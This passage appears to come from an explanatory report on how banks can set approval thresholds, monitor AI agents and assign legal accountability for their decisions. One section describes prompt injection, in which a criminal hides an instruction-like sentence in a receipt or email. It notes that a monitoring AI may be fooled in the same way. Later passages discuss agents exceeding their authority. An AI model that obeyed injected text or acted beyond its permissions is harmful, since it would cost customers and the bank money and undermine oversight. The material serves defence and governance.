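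What an agent learns also depends on which cases the developer included in training. An agent that has learned to stop when delivery records contradict each other may not stop at a new type of scam, because the scam looks nothing like the cases that taught it to stop.

### Text written to mislead an agent

Confidence scores and repeated runs are a poor defence against someone trying to deceive the agent. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it can confuse the two. In an attack called prompt injection, a criminal could hide a sentence worded like an instruction from the bank in a receipt or an email. The agent might follow it, even though a handler would probably find it odd.

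An agent can be as confident after accepting a false instruction as after reading a genuine document. Running it three times may produce the same wrong answer because every run reads the same text, and a second AI system that monitors the agent may also read that text and make the same mistake. The life insurer's tests mentioned earlier confirm that people can manipulate agents.

Error rates from ordinary tests don't apply to these attacks. If an agent wrongly pays one claim in 1,000 from honest customers, the bank can estimate its losses. But a criminal who discovers what persuades the agent will send similar claims repeatedly, from as many accounts as he controls. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of their study, so their results describe how agents behave when nobody is trying to trick them.

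A bank should therefore test for manipulation separately and repeat the tests as criminals find new methods. It also needs the runtime checks described earlier, because the agent won't recognise every attempt.

### What a test can't show about a live bank

The simulated customers in these tests are easier to deal with than many real ones. Shi and colleagues checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the customer made an error serious enough to spoil the task. But they acknowledge that these customers don't reproduce the bad grammar, local expressions and varying knowledge of real people. A real customer might also send three messages about her husband's death before she mentions the payment.

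Some of the tests contain mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the 2026 release that added the banking tasks, also fixed problems in the older ones. But *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the tests for Japanese, reports that the wider set still includes impossible tasks and tasks without a single right answer, and that its method of combining scores inflates some models' results. *J-tau* also finds that earlier versions in other languages relied mainly on machine translation, which made the conversations unnatural. A good score in English is weak evidence of how well an agent will handle customers who write to their bank in Polish or Urdu.

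A bank's mix of cases will also differ from the test's. Benchmark designers choose difficult tasks because easy ones wouldn't separate good models from bad ones, but most card disputes may be routine. An agent that passes half of τ-Banking could therefore get 95% of a bank's disputes right. At 4,000 disputes a day, it would still make 200 mistakes, and the bank couldn't tell from the benchmark score how many of them would be wrong refusals.

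The bank can test the agent more realistically by running it on the bank's own recent disputes without carrying out its decisions. That test would use real documents and customers' actual words, but those customers were dealing with people. Once customers learn that an agent pays most claims under £500 within seconds, some may dispute payments they made themselves, and criminals may keep their claims just below £500.

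## Where to set the approval threshold, and when to move it

The £500 refund limit in the earlier examples was an assumption. A bank can instead calculate its approval threshold, the value or risk above which the agent must get a person's approval. With invented but plausible figures for disputed payments, the threshold is about £1,070. Small changes in the figures can halve or triple it. The calculation also covers only one case at a time, so it doesn't account for small mistakes that an agent repeats thousands of times.

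### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the agent proposes to refund a disputed payment. The bank can let the refund go ahead, or have a handler check it first. The better choice depends on six figures:

- p is the chance that the agent is wrong.
- L is the loss if it is wrong, counting only what nobody can undo.
- d is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops.
- c is the cost of the review, including the delay.
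- f is the share of right actions that the reviewer overturns.
- M is the cost of overturning a right action.

Without a review, the bank can expect to lose p × L on each case. A review saves the share d of that loss. It also costs c every time, and it sometimes spoils an action that was right. So a review pays when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Suppose the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer stops 60% of its mistakes. Each review costs £5 for ten minutes of a handler's time, plus £1 for the customer's wait. The reviewer also overturns 2% of correct refunds, and each of those costs £20 in complaints and repeated work. The right-hand side is then £6 plus about 40p, and the left-hand side is 0.006 × L, so a review is worth its cost once L is above about £1,070.

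| What changes | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | £1,070 |
| The reviewer stops only 20% of mistakes | £3,200 |
| The agent is wrong in 2% of cases | £530 |
| The agent is wrong in 0.1% of cases | £10,670 |
| Overturning a right action costs £500, because a customer misses her rent | £2,650 |

The threshold applies to the loss, which may be much smaller than the payment. If the bank can recover three quarters of the money it wrongly refunds to card accounts, a loss threshold of £1,070 translates to a refund limit of £4,280. For a payment to a stranger's account, where the bank may recover nothing, the limit would be £1,070. The runtime check therefore needs a different limit for each type of payment.

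*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives almost the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It counts the errors that remain after review, without a separate term for correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. It concludes that a single confidence threshold generally won't suit every field in a document, because losses and review quality differ between fields.

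Perversely, the formula gives the agent more authority when reviewers get worse at checking it, raising the threshold from £1,070 to £3,200. This happens because the formula compares only review with no review. A bank could also improve the review, have a handler decide the case from scratch, or keep the action away from the agent.

### Doubtful cases

The 1% error rate is an average over easy and difficult claims. If the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong about a particular claim, a review is worth its cost when the claim is for more than about £106.

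The same reasoning can tell an agent how sure it must be before it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent with accurate confidence should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below:

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake)

If human approval costs £6 and a mistake costs £400, the agent should request approval unless it is at least 98.5% confident. This assumes the reviewer is always right. With the reviewer from the first example, who misses 40% of mistakes and overturns 2% of correct refunds, the threshold falls to about 97.3%.

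Models don't follow this rule by themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, including loan approvals, along with a stated accuracy for each prediction. They estimated the accuracy at which each model was as likely to escalate as to act. That accuracy was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models tended to escalate regardless of the accuracy.

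Telling models the costs helped some more than others. When a mistake cost four times as much as asking, a model should have asked whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without being told the costs, 76% when told, and 87% when it also had more time to reason. A small model trained to work out the expected cost chose correctly almost every time when it was told the chance of being right, but about 84% of the time when it wasn't. A bank rarely has such a figure for an individual dispute. Having ordinary software calculate and enforce the threshold is safer than describing the costs to the agent and relying on it to stop.

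### What each position has to assume

Refusals need their own figures, in which L has to be the customer's loss. When a bank wrongly refuses a £400 claim, it keeps the £400, so a bank that counted only its own losses would never pay to review a refusal.

Suppose 2% of the agent's refusals are wrong and a human reviewer catches 60% of those. Each time she overturns a correct refusal, the bank pays £400 it didn't owe. If she overturns 2% of correct refusals, a review is worth its cost only when a wrong refusal does more than about £1,150 of harm. If she overturns 0.5%, the threshold is about £660. Both figures exceed the £400 in dispute, so supporters of human review have to count harms beyond the disputed money, such as missed rent or the distress of being disbelieved.

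The three positions then rest on different claims:

| Position | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| People keep consequential decisions | A handler checks every £400 refusal | A wrong refusal does over £660 to £1,150 of harm, depending on the reviewer |
| Authority action by action | A handler checks refunds with over £1,070 at risk | The bank has measured the error rate and the quality of review for refunds, and has separate figures for other actions |
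| Wide delegation | The agent makes £5,000 payments alone, and the bank can't recover them | The agent is wrong in fewer than about one case in 470, or reviewers stop fewer than 13% of its mistakes |

A supporter of wide delegation can therefore argue either that the agent is excellent or that the reviewers are poor. The experiments described earlier support the second argument more, although people in them still stopped well over 13% of mistakes. If the reviewers are poor, the bank has a reason to fix the review before it lets £5,000 payments go unchecked.

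### Harms and people that an average hides

Some harms have no agreed monetary value, such as the weekend Amir lost when the bank wrongly froze his account. The bank can still use the formula to work backwards from its own policy. If it lets an agent refuse £400 claims without human approval, the formula gives the highest value the bank could be placing on a wrong refusal. Senior managers can then say whether they would defend that figure to a customer.

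An average error rate can also hide a group of customers who fare much worse. Suppose the agent is wrong about 0.5% of claims from nine customers in ten, and about 5.5% of claims from the rest, perhaps because they write in a second language. The average is still 1%, but the right threshold would be about £2,130 for most customers and £190 for the others. Under a common threshold of £1,070, a £600 claim from the smaller group goes unchecked even though a review would be well worth its cost. The bank could escalate claims based on the cause of the errors, such as a message in a language the agent handles badly, but only if it has compared error rates between groups.

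Customers may also learn where the threshold is. If dishonest claims gather just below £1,070 and the agent gets about 5% of the claims in that range wrong, the bank should review them, because at that error rate a review saves more than it costs on any claim above roughly £210. The bank should therefore measure errors near the threshold separately and send a random share of smaller claims to handlers. If it picks one claim in ten, someone who makes ten false claims has about a 65% chance of having at least one reviewed.

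### Small mistakes that repeat

An agent can lose a lot of money without making any single decision large enough to need approval. Suppose a bank's agents settle 50,000 small customer service cases a day, and a fault makes 1% of the decisions wrong. If each mistake costs £40, the bank loses £20,000 a day, or £100,000 if nobody notices for five days. Its total losses pass £1,070 after about 77 minutes, even though every case is far below the threshold.

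Lowering the threshold to £40 would not be worthwhile, because handlers would have to check all 50,000 cases at £6 each, costing £300,000 a day to prevent perhaps £12,000 of losses. Under the case-by-case formula, no individual case is worth reviewing, and that is correct. But the formula treats mistakes as independent, and here a single fault causes all of them. The bank needs to see only a few of the mistakes to find that fault.

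It can do this with a random sample. Suppose the normal error rate is 0.1%. A sample of 100 cases a day would usually contain one mistake every ten days, so three in a week would be a good reason to investigate. If the checkers recognise every mistake, the time needed to find three after the fault begins depends on the size of the sample:

| Cases sampled each day | Daily cost | Average time to find three mistakes | Loss by then |
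|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £300 | 6 days | £120,000 |
| 100 | £600 | 3 days | £60,000 |
| 500 | £3,000 | About 14 hours | £12,000 |

Checking a sample of 100 cases every day costs about £219,000 a year, as much as the fault costs in 11 days. Sampling saves money if faults like this would otherwise run for weeks until enough customers complained.

Daily totals take much less work to check, because software can add them up. They have to be fairly detailed, because an extra £20,000 would go unnoticed in the overall total of a bank that pays out £3 million a day. But if the whole £20,000 were mistaken refunds of foreign transaction fees, which normally come to £10,000 a day, the total for those refunds would triple. A £15,000 cap on them would stop the agent halfway through the first day, after about £10,000 of wrong payments. The bank would also need an alarm for unusually low totals, since a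 fault that withheld £40 from customers would never reach a cap.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. A wrong refusal might leave a note on a customer's file that makes the agent doubt her next claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this into a formula for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed:

Best share = (c − h) ÷ (2 × β × h)

Here c is again the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the bank should review everything when h is greater than c and nothing when h is smaller. If errors do spread, it can be best to review only some actions. In the book's example, the harm is a third of the cost of a review, and it is best to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. With c at £6 and h at £2, that corresponds to a β of about 1.28. Nobody has measured β for a bank's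 agent, so the formula is more useful for showing why a bank should check a share of low-harm actions than for choosing that share.

### When many agents make the same mistake

A customer wrongly refused by one bank can usually try another. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, all five refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model and it gives them the same answer, all five refuse one in ten.

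*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that when firms share a model, applying to more of them protects people far less than it seems to. Differences between firms can limit the effect of even deliberate unfairness. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a paper on hiring, cites a large study by Kline and colleagues in which American employers were on average 2.1% less likely to call back black applicants than white ones. But the employers varied a great deal, so someone turned away by one might get a fair hearing from the next. When language models share a bias, the same people can be shut out everywhere. Choosing different models helps only partly, because their mistakes also overlap, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found.

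A bank that puts the loss from a wrong loan refusal, L, at a few hundred pounds is assuming that the applicant can borrow elsewhere. If other lenders' agents would refuse her too, L is much larger, and the threshold should change so that more refusals get a review. The bank can't tell from its own records whether other lenders would refuse her. Gong argues that agents' effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent they are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them, though his model is largely untested.

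The same thing can happen inside one lender. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by researchers at Santander's AI lab, simulated 200 automated components that decide on credit. The applicants came from two equally creditworthy groups, but one had little credit history ("thin files"), so the components' estimates for that group were less certain.

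Each component lowered an applicant's score to allow for the uncertainty:

Score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

It then passed the required fairness check, which was to treat everyone with the same score alike. The uncertainty was 0.30 for the group with full files and 0.65 for the group with thin files. Suppose one applicant from each group has an estimate of 0.70, and the cut-off is an invented 0.50. If caution is 0.3, they score 0.61 and 0.505 respectively, and both get the loan. If caution rises to 0.4, they score 0.58 and 0.44, and the applicant with the thin file is refused.

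In the simulation, all 200 components became more cautious in response to the same signal about losses. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no component ever failed its fairness check.

The researchers then added a monitor for the whole population. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. The gap stayed at 5.2 points.

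The simulation shows that the checks on individual components can all pass while the overall result is unfair, but not how often this happens in real lending. The components were simple formulas instead of language models, and they belonged to a single credit population, so the result doesn't cover competing banks. The monitor also had perfect information about each applicant's group, which real lenders often lack, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues didn't estimate what the correction would cost. Even so, a bank has to compare outcomes across all its agents as well as set a threshold for each one.

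### How much evidence a higher threshold needs

If the agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the formula would raise the threshold for disputed payments about tenfold. A bank should want strong evidence before it makes that change.

A clean record is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it looks. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 cases without a mistake. So if the bank checks 3,000 independent cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a more precise figure of about 2,995 cases. If the bank finds one error, it needs around 4,740 cases in total to make the same claim. Checking 3,000 cases properly costs about £15,000, at £5 each.

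The cases also have to be independent. If 2,000 of the 3,000 disputes followed a data theft at one shop, the agent may have got them all right for the same reason, and the bank has learned much less than it would from 3,000 independent cases. The bank needs more cases if it tests for several kinds of error, such as the wrong amount or the wrong account. With five kinds, 95% confidence about each doesn't give the bank 95% confidence about all five. It would need about 4,600 clean cases for that.

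Success on small claims may not carry over to large ones, which attract more skilled criminals. A bank could raise the limit in steps, from £1,000 to £2,000 and then £4,000. Before each step, the agent would propose decisions on claims in the next range, and handlers would decide the same claims without seeing its proposals.

A new model or prompt weakens all this evidence. The large gap that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano suggests that even switching models within one supplier's range can change when an agent asks for help. Saxena, in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, reports that suppliers can update a model without telling the firms that use it, and that the firms that cope best assume any outside system can change without notice. A bank could run the agent every day on 200 old disputes with known answers. At 25p each, this would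 cost £50 a day and might reveal a change before customers noticed it.

Payment rules already give firms more freedom when their measured fraud rates are lower. Firms normally have to confirm a customer's identity before an online payment, for example with a code sent to the customer's phone. The British rules, *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, let a firm skip this check for a payment it considers low-risk if the amount is below a limit, a live risk analysis finds nothing abnormal, and the firm's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate. The European Banking Authority explains that the reference rate depends on the limit. According to *psd2 risk and reward* (2017), an article the consultancy Consult Hyperion wrote before the rules took effect, a firm with less fraud can skip the check for larger payments.

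A bank could copy the principle for its agents, with some changes. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments over 90 days, and it must be audited. Consult Hyperion points out that a firm could have many small frauds and still qualify. The rate also combines payments that had the extra check with payments that skipped it, so good results in one group could hide bad results in the other. For an agent, the bank should count mistakes as well as money, and track the cases the agent settles alone separately. It should also react faster. Consult Hyperion says a firm loses the exemption after its fraud rate exceeds the limit for two consecutive quarters. In that time, the £20,000-a-day fault would cost about £3.6 million.

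### Authority that nobody decided to grant

An agent's authority can also grow without any of this evidence. Saxena, who works at the Responsible AI Institute, describes payment agents that began by flagging anomalies for people to act on. Staff relaxed the confirmations because the agents were reliable, raised the thresholds because it made business sense, and connected new systems for new uses. After about eighteen months, she writes, the agents had high-risk powers that no one had decided to give them, and they still had the controls of a cautious pilot program.

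For example, the disputes agent might start with a £100 limit. A manager raises it to £250 before Christmas because the queue is long, and nobody lowers it in January. Another team lets the agent change customers' addresses so replacement cards arrive sooner. A year later the limit is £1,000, and the agent can send a new card to a new address and refund the old one. Each change had a sensible reason, but nobody approved an agent with all those powers.

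Saxena's account comes from conversations with unnamed banks and payment networks, and her institute promotes its own tool for reclassifying agents when their powers change. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) calls "authority creep" one of the dominant failures in practice, but it cites Saxena's article for this, so it isn't independent evidence. The pattern is still plausible, because each increase in an agent's authority saves somebody time immediately and nobody is clearly responsible for the added risk.

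Joshi and colleagues propose treating the threshold as part of the bank's written policy, so that raising it would require permission from a higher authority and could not be done by quietly changing a setting. They have built a prototype that checks agents' actions against such policies and records which version applied to each decision. The procedure for approving changes is still an open problem. Banks will have to write much of this themselves, because the American guidance on managing models, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, as Joshi and colleagues note, while leaving each bank responsible for governing them.

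A limit can also have an end date. If the manager's increase to £250 expired on 10 January, someone would have to argue for keeping it.

### Taking authority away

A threshold should be harder to raise than to lower. In the design by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, no agent gains authority automatically. An increase needs documented human approval, evidence from stress tests, a time limit and a way to reverse it, and important changes also need independent validation. A decrease can happen immediately. This makes sense because lowering a threshold by mistake usually takes up some handlers' time, while raising one by mistake can lose money that nobody can recover.

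Lowering authority isn't free, though, because handlers get more cases and customers wait longer, so the response should fit the problem. The disputes agent might have rules like these:

| What the bank finds | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, or staff change the prompt | The limit drops to £250 until the agent passes its tests again |
| Three mistakes of the same kind in a week's sample | The agent needs approval for that kind of action |
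| Many refunds just below the limit | A person reviews that range of claims |
| The agent tries something outside its permissions | The bank suspends it and investigates |
| The approval for the limit expires | The limit returns to its previous level |

A bank can also watch for changes in the agent's usual mix of decisions. Say the agent normally pays 80% of claims, refuses 8% and escalates 12%. If the share it escalates falls to 3%, something has probably changed, even if no decision has broken a rule. In another simulation, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compared a monitor of this kind with one that only counted prohibited actions. The median warning before a violation was 65 steps with the first monitor and 12 with the second. However, they had designed the simulation so that harmless changes came before violations, and a real fault might give no such warning.

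The bank should settle these rules before it sees the results. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* includes among them the number of cases that reviewers can handle. If no threshold keeps errors low enough with the staff available, the system doesn't qualify to work alone, and the bank must not loosen the threshold afterwards so that it does. A long review queue is a reason to hire more reviewers or narrow the agent's job.

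### A matrix to use alongside the formula

Some decisions are too hard to put into numbers. A simpler guide is the Decision Delegation Matrix by Sisodia. Its top row is the boundary for serious decisions described earlier, and its bottom row covers minor ones:

| | Weak independent checks | Strong independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or hard to undo | Human-owned: AI finds and organises information, and people decide | Co-decision: AI recommends or prepares the action, and a person signs it off |
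| Minor or easy to undo | Assist or experiment: someone checks the AI's work before using it | Bounded execution: AI carries out selected actions within limits, with monitoring and a way to reverse them |

A £400 refund to the customer's own card would fall under bounded execution. A large payment to a new account, whose details the bank can confirm, would be a co-decision. People would decide whether to close an account on suspicion of crime, because the bank may never find out whether the customer was innocent. Sisodia's test for delegating more is whether a decision is "sufficiently verifiable, reversible, and bounded relative to its consequence". He presents the matrix as a way to organise existing research, and it isn't a regulatory standard.

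The matrix and the formula give different results for very accurate agents. If an agent is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the formula allows it to send an £8,000 payment that the bank can't recover, because a review would cost about £6.40 and save only £4.80 on average. The matrix still requires a signature. Spending the extra £1.60 seems reasonable while the 0.1% is estimated from a few thousand smaller cases, but it would be harder to justify after years of good results on payments of that size.

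The formula and the matrix also give different results for decisions that nobody can check well, such as how to answer a complaint about rudeness. Reviewers would stop few mistakes, so under the formula review isn't worth the money and the agent acts alone. Under the matrix, a person checks the answer before it goes out. The matrix is more convincing here, because a bank that can't tell a right answer from a wrong one can't measure p either, and any threshold it calculated would rest on a guess.

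However, a bank can't use the matrix to choose between a £500 and a £5,000 limit for refunds, and the matrix doesn't account for the cost of review. A bank could use the matrix to decide which actions an agent may ever take alone, and then use the formula to set the limit for each.

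## Who is answerable when an agent decides

A bank can let an AI agent refuse a loan, but the bank still has to answer for the refusal. In Britain, the EU and the United States, the law holds the firm that used the agent responsible for its mistakes, not the agent. In Britain, a named manager is sometimes responsible as well. The dispute is about whether this responsibility stops a bank from delegating such decisions or only requires it to meet certain conditions first.

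A refused loan is a good test because it attracts more law than a refused £400 refund:

| Law | What it requires when an agent refuses a loan | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | A legal exception, and a person who will reconsider | Yes, since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards, including a person who will reconsider | Yes, since February 2026 |
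| EU AI Act | Human oversight, logs and risk controls for credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for the refusal | Yes, since the 1970s |

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Whether refusing a £400 refund is significant enough depends on what the customer stands to lose.

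There are three exceptions. A firm may automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee give final approval. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a similar argument in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether someone will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan based on unfavourable information from SCHUFA, she asked the agency how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only produced scores,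 while lenders made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. The lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency that could explain it would otherwise have had no duty to do so.

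SCHUFA was a separate company from the bank that used its score. When a bank's own agent recommends a refusal to a handler, the question is usually whether the handler is really involved in the decision. Guidance from the European data protection authorities requires the involvement of a person with the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture does not count. A handler who confirms 50 refusals a week without opening the files probably fails that test, even if the bank has classified the agent as "recommend". A bank that wants to rely on human involvement therefore has a legal reason to measure how many errors its handlers catch.

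The Court went further in February 2025, in a case about a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data, and that a copy of a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. A bank can't meet that standard with a general description of how its lending agent works.

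The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 so that a firm could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A bank no longer needs to meet one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. It can let an agent refuse loans on its own if the bank tells customers about those decisions, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides a person who can intervene.

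The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, a bank must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's behaviour or circumstances. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

Stricter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. To automate such a decision, a bank generally needs the customer's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with either a contract or a law that calls for the decision. An agent could trigger these limits more easily than an older scoring model, because it reads whatever the customer writes. If an applicant explains a missed payment by mentioning chemotherapy and the agent takes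 this into account, the bank may need a person to make the decision.

### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A firm that uses one will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who must be able to override or stop the system. They don't have to approve every loan, so a bank could comply while its agent acts alone on most applications.

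These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law dated 27 July postponed them days before the deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* (2026), a French legal analysis, stresses that the delay did not change the requirements on logging, human oversight, documentation and risk management.

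Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the new dates are fixed, so firms shouldn't plan on another extension. It also describes a transitional rule that could matter more to banks than the delay. A system already in service on 2 December 2027 falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore launch a lending agent in November 2027 and argue that the duties don't apply. Agents tend to get new models and tools, though, and each one would weaken that argument.

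The Act also exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, so its oversight duties for credit scoring would not have helped Amir, whose bank froze his account on payday. The data protection rules matter more in his case.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American law focuses more on whether a rejected loan applicant learns why than on who rejected her. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and it can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

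This last condition is the difficult one for an AI agent to meet, because its explanation may not match what produced the refusal. A bank can reduce the problem by having the agent collect the applicant's income and debts from her documents, then having ordinary software apply its lending rules to those figures. The bank would then know which rule she failed, although the agent might still have copied a figure wrongly.

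A November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B dealt with discrimination and left the duty to give reasons alone.

### The manager who answers for the agent

In Britain, a senior manager can be answerable as well as the bank. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a written statement lists the areas each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it proves that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

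A case from before AI agents illustrates what this involves. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly checked whether its supplier was ready.

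Suppose a lending agent wrongly refuses loans to 300 people after its supplier updates the model without notice. One senior manager approved the agent after a demonstration by the supplier, and has since looked only at reports on speed and cost. Another saw the results of a test on 3,000 past applications, tracks how many refusals customers successfully appeal, and has the agent rerun a set of old cases every day to detect changes. The harm to customers is the same, but the second manager has a much better defence, since the regime doesn't punish a manager merely because an agent was wrong.

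The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, concluded that the regime works well as long as AI only recommends and a person decides. Oversight gets harder when AI prepares actions for a person to authorise. When AI acts within limits and a person only monitors it, the Review expects "meaningful human control" to be hard to demonstrate. No firm that responded asked for a different model of accountability, but firms wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), a summary of responses to an earlier consultation, also reported that respondents thought the regime was sufficient for AI.

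The Review argues that personal accountability has another benefit. A bank racing to automate could treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a manager can't as easily disregard the loss of her career.

The Mills Review recommends clarifying how accountability rules apply, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). The FCA's publication of 19 October only partly does this. It contains 20 short case studies, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that it covers tools bought from suppliers or embedded in other systems, as well as those a firm builds. According to National Law Review, senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and seek expert help when needed. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, an opinion piece for Investment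 Week, Rundle (2026) complains that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. His complaint is fair, since a manager can't tell from this advice how many test cases or sample checks would be enough.

Legal 500 reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in October that his priority was to use existing powers fully, so the regulator isn't about to use new law to settle who is answerable. The FCA will, however, extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses.

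British regulators also don't require a separate senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology. For a lending agent, the head of lending seems a better choice, because she would answer for the same loan refusals if her staff made them. The operations chief could answer for keeping the agent running and within its technical limits. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says a firm should be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it.

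The handler who approves the agent's proposals also has duties, because the FCA's basic conduct rules, including one on skill and care, apply to most staff. But if a bank gave her two minutes per file and no access to the original records, the fault for a bad refusal would lie mainly with whoever designed her job, even if the bank were tempted to blame her.

### What American examiners ask

American regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing models excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers.

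On 4 November the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners that does cover agents, under the heading "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. It creates no new duties. Its main idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to get closer attention.

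Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the question of whether the people overseeing an agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. This question is close to the European test of meaningful involvement. The framework also notes that testing a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with each update or new prompt.

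Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that a bank may treat an action outside the agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the action looks reasonable. For example, if an agent with no authority to pay refunds pays one that the bank owed, the bank still has a control problem to fix.

In October, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, described American regulators already asking banks what stops agents from exceeding their authority, whether the bank can trace their decisions and how it would shut them down. Oddly, an American bank faces few binding rules on how much authority it can give a lending agent, but it must by law explain each refusal.

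### One wrongly refused loan

Nadia, an invented customer, applies to a British bank for an £8,000 car loan over three years. She earns £2,300 a month after tax, spends £1,500 and pays £210 on an earlier loan. The new loan would cost £240 a month, leaving her £350. The bank requires borrowers to have at least £200 left each month.

A debt company recently bought an applicant's earlier loan, so it appears twice on her credit file. The lending agent counts both entries, calculates that she would have only £140 left, and refuses her application.

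The bank has to tell Nadia about the automated decision and how to challenge it. "Your existing commitments are too high" would truthfully explain why the agent refused her, and an American lender could use similar words. But she couldn't find the mistake from that sentence. She could spot it at once if the letter listed two loans at £210 a month.

The bank has the power to reverse the refusal and must give her access to a person who can intervene. That person needs the authority to approve the loan and has to look at the credit file, because if they only rerun the agent, it will probably count the duplicated loan twice again. If the credit agency created the duplicate, it should correct its file, but the bank can reconsider without waiting for the correction.

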